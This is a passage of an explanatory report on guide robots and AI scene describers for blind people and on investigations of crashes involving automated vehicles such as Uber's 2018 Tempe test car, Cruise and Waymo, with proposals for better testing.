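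The planner also has to know where the person is. The simplest assumption is that they keep a fixed position beside the robot, but people take time to follow its movements. Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, recorded three visually impaired people and six sighted people in eye masks walking with a robot. In their model, the person closes only part of the gap at each step:

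new offset = α × (offset if the person had not moved) + (1 − α) × usual offset

The offset is the person's position relative to the robot. If α is 0, the person keeps up perfectly. If α is 0.5 and the robot sidesteps 40 centimetres to get round a chair, the person is 20 centimetres short of their usual position after that step and 10 centimetres short after the next. A planner that assumes a fixed offset might therefore lead them into a chair that it calculates they have already passed.

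When fitted to each person separately, this model had errors 16% smaller than the fixed offset did. But a single version of the model fitted to everyone did worse than a fixed offset fitted to each person, so a robot probably needs to learn how its own user walks.

Kim and colleagues also added a filter that blocks actions likely to cause a collision involving the robot, the person or the space between them. In simulations with perfect sensors, the filter raised the share of journeys without a collision from 32% to 96% at its best setting. With noisy sensors, the share rose from 52% to 84%.

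Milo, the robot built by Golemo and colleagues, learns in simulation with separate penalties for its own collisions and its handler's. Sensors in its handle measure the handler's position. On real obstacle courses, its handlers had fewer collisions than with a planner that did not track changes in their position. That planner also lacked Milo's memory of obstacles that had gone out of view, so tracking the handler may explain only part of the improvement.

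A robot that plans only for itself may treat its user as an obstacle. In *See Spot Guide*, Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues (2024) attached a handle to Spot, a large four-legged industrial robot. In pilot tests the handle was too short, so the handler drifted into view of a rear camera and the robot moved erratically. A longer handle solved the problem.

### Trials with blind people

Liu and colleagues reasonably used blindfolded volunteers because they could not rule out collisions, but sighted people have not learned to rely on hearing or to follow a harness. Twenty of the 21 people in the main trial by Hata and colleagues were also sighted. All 21 completed the simple navigation tasks, which shows that people can follow such a robot but provides little evidence about whether it would keep a blind person safe.

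GuideNav provides better evidence. A researcher first drives the robot along a route by remote control while it records images. The robot later repeats the route by matching its camera view to those images. Three experienced guide-dog handlers, two totally blind and one with a little sight, used it on familiar outdoor routes, including one of about a kilometre each way. A blindfolded guide-dog trainer also walked a standard evaluation course with it.

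Over 4.9 kilometres, the robot made all 46 turns correctly. It had one collision, on the trainer's course, and researchers had to intervene six times. The collision count overstates the robot's safety, because GuideNav has no component for steering round new obstacles and a researcher had to guide the robot past anything unexpected in its way. The three handlers' record of no collisions in 4.2 kilometres therefore depended partly on the researchers. The robot's average speed was about 0.66 metres per second, less than half the 1.4 metres per second that the same team thinks a guide robot should be able to reach.

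The two totally blind handlers rated the robot's usability at 92.5 and 95 out of 100. The trainer gave it 52.5, compared with 80 for a guide dog. She found the robot's movements abrupt and missed feeling through the harness that the dog was slowing down before a curve, which is useful information for someone who can't see the curve.

Other recent trials with blind people covered narrower tasks:

- Cai, Shehan and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation beyond Wayfinding*, built a robot that helps people use lifts, doors and chairs. It points its head at a door handle, says how high the handle is, and moves out of the way while the person opens the door. The researchers found this safer and more efficient than a cane or a robot that did not adapt to the user.
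- *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) describes guide-dog users walking with a quieter robot along a preset straight path and on stairs. Noise matters because footsteps and motors can mask the sounds that blind people use to find their way.
- In *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025), 18 blind or visually impaired people walked with a robot that researchers secretly controlled. This method can show what people want from a guide robot, but not whether a robot can do it by itself.
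- *CANINE* (2026) presents a system that coaches people to use a robot guide dog, and includes a case study with one visually impaired user.

Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that people in Suzhou can already use an app to book one of dozens of guide robots, which announce obstacles and red lights. *China unveils first wheeled-legged guide robot* (Shen and Zhang, 2026) reports that another Chinese robot has success rates in avoiding obstacles of at least 99% indoors and 96% outdoors. If the outdoor figure applies to each obstacle separately, a person who meets 20 obstacles on a walk could have up to a 56% chance of at least one failure. A failure could be as minor as the robot brushing a hedge or as serious as it leading its user into a lamp post.

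### Refusing to step into traffic

Guide robots can already refuse some commands. Pressing the right-turn button on the 2022 robot by Hwang and colleagues makes its planner favor paths to the right, but the robot still avoids blocked paths and stops if something is too close in front. The filter by Kim and colleagues has a similar effect. These safeguards deal with walls, furniture and people nearby.

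Refusing to cross a road is harder because the danger may still be far away. At 1 metre per second, a blind person and their guide take seven seconds to cross a road seven metres wide, and a car at 50 km/h travels 97 metres in that time. The cameras on the 2022 robot covered only two or three metres ahead. A guide robot would also have to predict whether the car will stop, and keep still even if its user says "forward" or pulls on the handle.

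None of these research teams reports testing such a refusal. Hata and colleagues list intelligent disobedience only as "possible" for Spot. DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang (2023) built a robot that takes directions from tugs on its handle, but *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control* leaves refusing unsafe directions to future work.

The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *“赛博导盲犬”上岗，视障人士出行更顺畅* (2026) describes more advanced behaviour in a Chengdu robot, which stops at traffic lights and brakes when an electric bike suddenly appears. This is encouraging, but the article gives no failure rate, and stopping at a red light doesn't show that the robot would refuse a mistaken command to cross when the pedestrian light is green but a driver runs a red light.

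Researchers could test whether a guide robot refuses unsafe commands by using a remote-controlled foam car on a closed road. The user would say "forward" each time, sometimes with the car approaching and sometimes with the road clear. Researchers would need to count both dangerous crossings and needless refusals, since a robot that never left the kerb would make no dangerous crossings. They should also include a car too quiet for the user to hear, because users most need the robot's help when they cannot hear the danger.

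### When a good caption is dangerous

Blind people can also use vision-language models on phones or smart glasses to describe their surroundings. These models don't physically guide anyone, so they can protect people only through the information they give. Developers have also long hoped to use them for dangerous decisions. *Is it safe to cross?* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4V to rate the safety of street crossings for the user of a guide robot.

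Suppose a blind person photographs the pavement ahead and the app answers, "A sunny shopping street with people sitting outside a café on the left." An electric scooter is lying across the pavement two steps ahead. The caption is good for sighted readers, who would notice the scooter themselves. But because it doesn't mention the scooter, the blind person may go from not knowing whether the way is clear to wrongly believing that it is. A safer answer would begin with the scooter, how far away it is and which side has room to pass.

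*Focus Where It Counts* (2026) attributes this problem to models designed for general captioning, which describe a scene without prioritizing what matters most to the user's safety. Objects on the ground that a sighted person would ignore can trip a person with low vision. The paper proposes ordering descriptions by importance, because users may have to act before hearing the whole answer.

A model may be able to find hazards but not mention them unasked. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), one set of instructions tells models to include obstacles, distances and actions, and to avoid obvious warnings. These instructions help models give useful answers, but a model that follows them is not volunteering the warning. The best models did well at giving unrequested warnings in the DailySafe conversations described earlier. But those conversations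 were not designed around blind users, and a danger that a sighted user would notice without help may matter much more to a blind user.

*VIABLE* (2026), a test of AI models that grade answers given to blind users, lists 11 kinds of failure. They include leaving out important visible information, omitting a safety warning, and giving a definite answer based on a blurred picture. A describer can therefore fail without stating anything false, so accuracy scores alone don't show whether it is safe.

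### Checking an answer without sight

The rate of false statements depends heavily on the task. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that commercial software reads printed English text with 99% accuracy but printed Arabic with less than 75%. *SceneScout* (2025) found that most of an AI system's descriptions of street images were accurate, but its errors were often subtle and plausible, which made them hard to detect without seeing the image.

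Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about how they check the answers of apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. They found four main methods.

Blind people can check an AI describer by trying it where they already know the answer. One participant took an app to a familiar bar, where it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. They can also use other senses. When an app suggested that a package held ice pops or ice cream bars, the user could feel that it was corn on the cob. People also ask someone sighted, especially about important matters.

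The fourth method is to compare apps or find another source of information. One participant asked an app to read the extension number on their office phone, then called that number and reached the school counsellor, which showed that the number was wrong. But when two apps disagreed over whether an object was a clock or a hat, the user knew only that at least one was wrong. Agreement can also mislead if both apps use similar models and make the same mistake.

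These methods work best when a mistake would do little harm and there is time to check. A person can shake a can to check whether it contains beans, but cannot safely step into the road to check for cars. Many participants avoided using AI for visual tasks when they could not easily verify the results. This is sensible, but it means that people avoid the apps where they have the fewest other sources of information.

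The participants disagreed about whether it would help if the apps gave confidence ratings. One, whose cat an app had identified as a rattlesnake, said a low rating would have given the answer some context. Another pointed out that the system would be relying on its own measurements. Others did not want to spend time interpreting the extra information. A confidence rating would be useful for deciding whether to ask a person for help, but only if low ratings reliably go with mistakes.

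Participants also wanted to challenge the AI's answers. Be My AI described one participant's white cane as a hiking pole, and continued to do so when the participant asked which of the two it was. Similarly, a guide robot might keep reporting that the path is clear when its user asks whether a sound to the left is a bicycle. The robot should at least stop and check, because the user may be perceiving something that it cannot.

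*From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) surveys design rules for AI assistants for blind people. These assistants should state only what they can verify, leave out irrelevant background, say when an image is too dark or blurred, and pass tasks they can't do reliably to a human. Passing the task to a human makes sense for reading a medicine label, but in traffic there may be no time to reach a volunteer. The assistant should then tell the user to stay where they are, if they are somewhere safe.

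### Too much talk and too little control

Speech competes with the sounds that blind people use to judge traffic and find their way. In the GuideNav paper, Hwang and colleagues warn that devices giving directions by sound or vibration often distract and tire their users. Descriptions also take time to hear. Hsu and colleagues assumed 0.3 seconds per word for drivers, and at that rate a 40-word description takes 12 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover about 17 metres before it ended, and part of it would already be out of date.

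One solution is to use less speech. *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions* (Azania, 2026) describes Mobilio, an app that guides people with beeps. People using it with a cane arrived up to 13% faster and had 41% fewer indoor collisions than people using a cane with Google Maps. The comparison somewhat favors Mobilio, because Google Maps isn't designed to guide people around furniture.

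Physical guidance can also replace some spoken directions. A visually impaired man who tested a prototype robot for Cai and colleagues spent about 30 seconds looking for a door handle. He found it more effective when the robot pointed with its head than when it spoke clock directions, and suggested adding speech only to give the handle's height.

The opposite approach is for the robot to explain its movements, so that the user knows more than a guide dog's handler would. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) tested spoken explanations with 12 people. Users could choose silence, brief warnings or full explanations, but urgent warnings were always on. Only two participants were blind or visually impaired. The other ten wore eye masks and may have welcomed explanations that an experienced blind traveller would find tiresome.

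A robot can also take away decisions that people want to make themselves. The man who tested the prototype for Cai and colleagues wanted to start and stop the robot at will. Their design lets users confirm or override the robot's actions with a button, and Milo's handle has buttons for pausing, changing speed and requesting turns. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed said that when a sighted person helps with a form, the two of them talk it through and the helper doesn't take over.

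Independence can also mean needing less help from other people. A woman who tested the Chengdu robot after 60 years of blindness said she had never dared to go out alone. She hopes one day to visit friends without troubling her family. A robot that makes most of the decisions might be an improvement for her, but an experienced guide-dog handler could find it restrictive. This is a good reason to let users adjust how much control they have.

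Many systems also seem to assume a typical blind user who sees nothing and has no other disability. The GuideNav handler with some remaining sight rated the system's usability at only 32.5 on her first route and 40 on her second. Hwang and colleagues suggest that her remaining sight may have made her less comfortable with automatic guidance, but this is a guess, since she was the only such person in the trial. Even a little sight can change what information is useful. Someone who can see the edge of a bright pavement may want help only with steps and glass doors, and someone who sees well in daylight may need much more help at night.

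Alharbi and colleagues add that designers often overlook blind people who have other disabilities, or who use languages and products the apps handle badly. One participant pointed out that a feedback form is no use to someone who cannot type. A system could ask users what they can see and hear and how they communicate, then let them change the settings as conditions change. It would still have to treat the answers as a starting point, because a user who can usually hear approaching cars may not hear one beside noisy roadworks.

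## Accidents and complaints involving deployed vehicles and robots

A blind pedestrian's safety also depends on the drivers they meet, some of which are now automated systems. Crash investigations can reconstruct what such a system detected and did to within a tenth of a second, but they rarely reveal whether the system estimated what the person in front of it had noticed.

### What the law asks of human drivers

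Britain's Highway Code already covers people who may not perceive a vehicle. *Road users requiring extra care* warns that children and older people may misjudge a driver's speed, people with impaired hearing may not be aware of an approaching vehicle, and blind people may not see it. The *Introduction* adds that impaired sight or hearing "may not be obvious", and gives the greatest responsibility to those who can do the most harm.

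Under most of these rules, drivers should slow down wherever somebody is likely to have missed something, such as near a school or beside parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans. Drivers don't have to judge what a particular pedestrian has noticed. Slowing down also protects people whom the driver has misjudged. According to the Code, a car at 40 mph (64 km/h) will probably kill a pedestrian it hits, while at 20 mph the chance is about 1 in 20. Breaking a rule worded with "MUST" is a crime. Breaking any other rule is not a crime in itself, but a court can use it as evidence of liability.

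American states have more specific laws on blind pedestrians, which are collected in the American Council of the Blind's *White Cane Laws for States*. In California, a driver who fails to yield to someone with a white cane or guide dog, or to take all reasonably necessary precautions, can be jailed for up to six months. Florida requires drivers to stop fully. Colorado requires a full stop for anyone whose blindness, deafness or difficulty in walking is "obviously apparent", though drivers can seldom see that a pedestrian is deaf.

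A blind person without a cane still has the ordinary rights of a pedestrian, according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Blind pedestrians* and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The state driving manuals also contain advice that a designer could easily get wrong. California's manual tells drivers not to honk at a blind person, who cannot tell who the horn is meant for and may be startled. It also tells them to stop within five feet of the crosswalk at a light or stop sign, so that the person can hear the engine. The tall van described earlier should stop well back so that a sighted pedestrian can see past it, but a blind pedestrian may need it to stop close by. An electric van may be too quiet to hear even at that distance.

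The British government plans to hold self-driving vehicles to a similar standard. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out draft principles for deciding which vehicles may use public roads. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* states that these vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and lists hazard anticipation and interaction with other road users among the expected behaviours.

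### Tempe, 2018: two people who had not noticed

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

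| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
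| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane.

The headline of Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* refers to a different flaw. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so the unstable classification was the more direct problem.

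The car's perception failed, which caused its prediction to fail. Estimating what the woman had noticed would not have fixed either failure, because the car only had to predict that someone walking across the road would keep walking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away. Within the software's braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, or 62 metres with a one-second delay.

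The car's actions made the outcome worse. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent false alarms from causing needless emergency manoeuvres. By the time the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was also off during testing.

The operator had not noticed the pedestrian either. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. A camera filmed her, but Uber rarely checked such recordings, and only afterwards. The software was designed to rely on her to step in, but it did not alert her when it detected the emergency. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

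The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Of these accidents, this one gives the strongest reason to estimate people's awareness, but the person whose awareness mattered most was the operator inside the car. Even a simple distraction warning, like those now required in new European cars, might have made her look up in time.

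Uber later added a second operator and live monitoring of operators' attention. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have recognised the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is plausible, but Uber's engineers already knew how this crash had happened, which made their task much easier than anticipating the next one.

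### San Francisco, 2023: the person under the car

The collision on 2 October 2023 involved a Nissan with a human driver and a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering firm to investigate. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two firms' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of a junction as both vehicles drove towards her. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. She was probably signalling to that traffic and did not look towards the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later.

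The Cruise car had the information it needed to predict the first collision. Almost two seconds beforehand, its predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a crash, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users. An estimate that she had not seen the Nissan would have strengthened the prediction. Checking whether the two paths crossed would have been simpler and might have been enough.

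The car could also have reacted to the first collision, which its camera recorded. At that moment it was travelling at 17.6 mph, about 23 metres from where it would hit her. Hard braking from that speed takes about 5 metres. Instead, the car kept its speed and then accelerated slightly. The engineering firm calculated that the car could have avoided her completely even if it had started braking only as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent its first braking command about half a second after she entered the lane.

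The car's worst decision was to set off again, about a twentieth of a second after stopping, to pull over. Its software had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It then stopped because it had detected abnormal wheel movement, not a person, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

In this second stage, whatever the woman knew, the car needed to remember that a person had been in front of it and could not have vanished, and to treat moving as dangerous until somebody had checked. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see that she had been hit, but by then the car was already moving. Pulling over usually protects people, but here it caused further injury because the car had misjudged the situation.

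The aftermath also shows how much outsiders depend on companies for information. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the state did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The company said it was "profoundly remorseful", according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

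### Santa Monica, 2026: a child behind a parked car

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried between that car and the large SUV in front of it to cross the road. A driverless Waymo taxi coming the other way hit the child. The child fell, then walked to the kerb with only minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because the company had not released a video. If both figures are right, the car's fast reaction greatly reduced the danger, since a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of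 one at 6 mph.

However, the comparison concerns a driver in "this same situation", so it does not address whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly to begin with. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Those two miles per hour above the lower limit may have mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance always removes the same amount from the square of a car's speed, which here was

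17² − 6² = 253

At 15 mph, the speed squared is only 225, so a car that started braking at the same distance from the child would have stopped before reaching them. This calculation is rough because it uses rounded speeds. A slower car would also have arrived later, when the child might have been somewhere else.

The SUV hid the child, so the car had nobody whose awareness it could estimate, as with the parked lorry described earlier. The remaining question is whether the car chose a suitable speed for children it could not yet see, which is a problem of occlusion-aware planning. Under the Highway Code, human drivers should slow down near schools and parked vehicles, whether or not a child is visible.

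The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's similar inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is examining whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency also asked Waymo how its cars detect children and what paths the software had predicted. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary findings in March 2026.

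Local opinion was divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes a parent from a street-safety group who thought more Waymo cars and better street design would make children safer. The Teamsters union, which also objects to robotaxis because they threaten jobs, called on the state to suspend Waymo's permit.

### Passing stopped school buses

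American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children off. The rule protects children who run out without looking, and drivers can follow it without judging what any child has seen. In 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus while its stop arm was extended and children were getting off. The agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

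Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the following November, NHTSA began an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

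The published accounts do not show whether the cars failed to recognise the buses' signals or recognised them and chose the wrong action. Either way, a car that always waited for a stopped bus would protect these children better than one that drove past after estimating that the children had seen the car.

### The toddler on the crossing

In August 2026, a two-year-old fell while crossing a street in San Francisco with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports both his account and Waymo's. The father says a Waymo car had begun moving from a stop sign as she stumbled, and that he rushed forward with her pushchair to get between them. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes she could easily have been killed. Waymo says its sensors had detected the father and daughter, and that the car had stopped before he pushed the pushchair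 in front of it.

The father also said the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop. That was reasonable, because he had about a second to decide, and his daughter could have died if he had trusted the signal and the car had not stopped.

If Waymo is right, the car's perception and braking worked, but it did not signal clearly enough what it was going to do. It would have needed to account for what the father believed about the car, as well as whether he had seen it. Stopping earlier, or not moving off until the crossing was clear, would probably have reassured him more than a display. If the father is right, the car may have predicted that the child would keep walking and reacted too late when she fell. The car's recordings could establish the order of events, which is unclear from the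 published accounts alone. Waymo says it is still working on how its cars communicate their movements.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Some complaints about delivery robots concern obstruction. In her essay *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described crossing a road in Pittsburgh and finding a Starship robot on the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. The traffic lights changed while she was still in the road. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot stopping in front of a man on a mobility scooter and the two colliding.

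In both cases the robot got in the way by stopping, which is a natural choice for a robot that is unsure what to do. Ackerman could see the robot, but she could not step up the kerb beside it as a person on foot could have, so the robot needed to allow for how she moved. A blind pedestrian might be able to step around a silent, stationary robot but discover it only when their cane hits it. A robot could help by making a quiet sound as someone approaches and by never waiting on a ramp.

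### Safety records and missing evidence

Individual crashes are a poor guide to how safe a company's cars are overall. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. Waymo reports that its cars have a lower rate of crashes that cause injuries than human drivers on similar types of road. Waymo's *New Study* describes a research paper comparing 11 types of crash, and reports better protection for pedestrians and cyclists. Both comparisons come from Waymo, but they cover far more driving than any accident investigation does.

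A lower crash rate does not show that the cars model what people have noticed. Cars that obey speed limits, brake quickly and can't be distracted by a phone should hit fewer people even without modeling this. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports Waymo's disclosure that it uses AI to predict what other road users will do. But software can make such predictions without estimating whether people have seen the car, as the crossing predictors described earlier do.

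Official crash records don't show what the people involved had seen. The Santa Monica record, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists the weather, road type, injury, airbags and software version, but not whether the child had seen the car. The company whose car was involved submits the report, and according to the page, involvement in a crash does not establish fault.

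Crash records also leave out the accidents that a car prevented. Suppose two companies each report ten collisions with pedestrians who had not noticed the car. If one company's cars met 10,000 such pedestrians and the other's met 100, the first avoided hitting 99.9% of them and the second 90%, but their records would look the same. Complaints can reveal some near misses, but a pedestrian who never noticed the car will not report that it braked for them.

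Companies could provide better evidence by replaying recorded encounters through their software. In one replay, engineers would change only the direction of the pedestrian's head and see whether the predicted path changes. In another, they would remove that information and check whether the car still brakes in time. The replays should include ordinary encounters as well as crashes, because a software change that prevents one collision might cause others.
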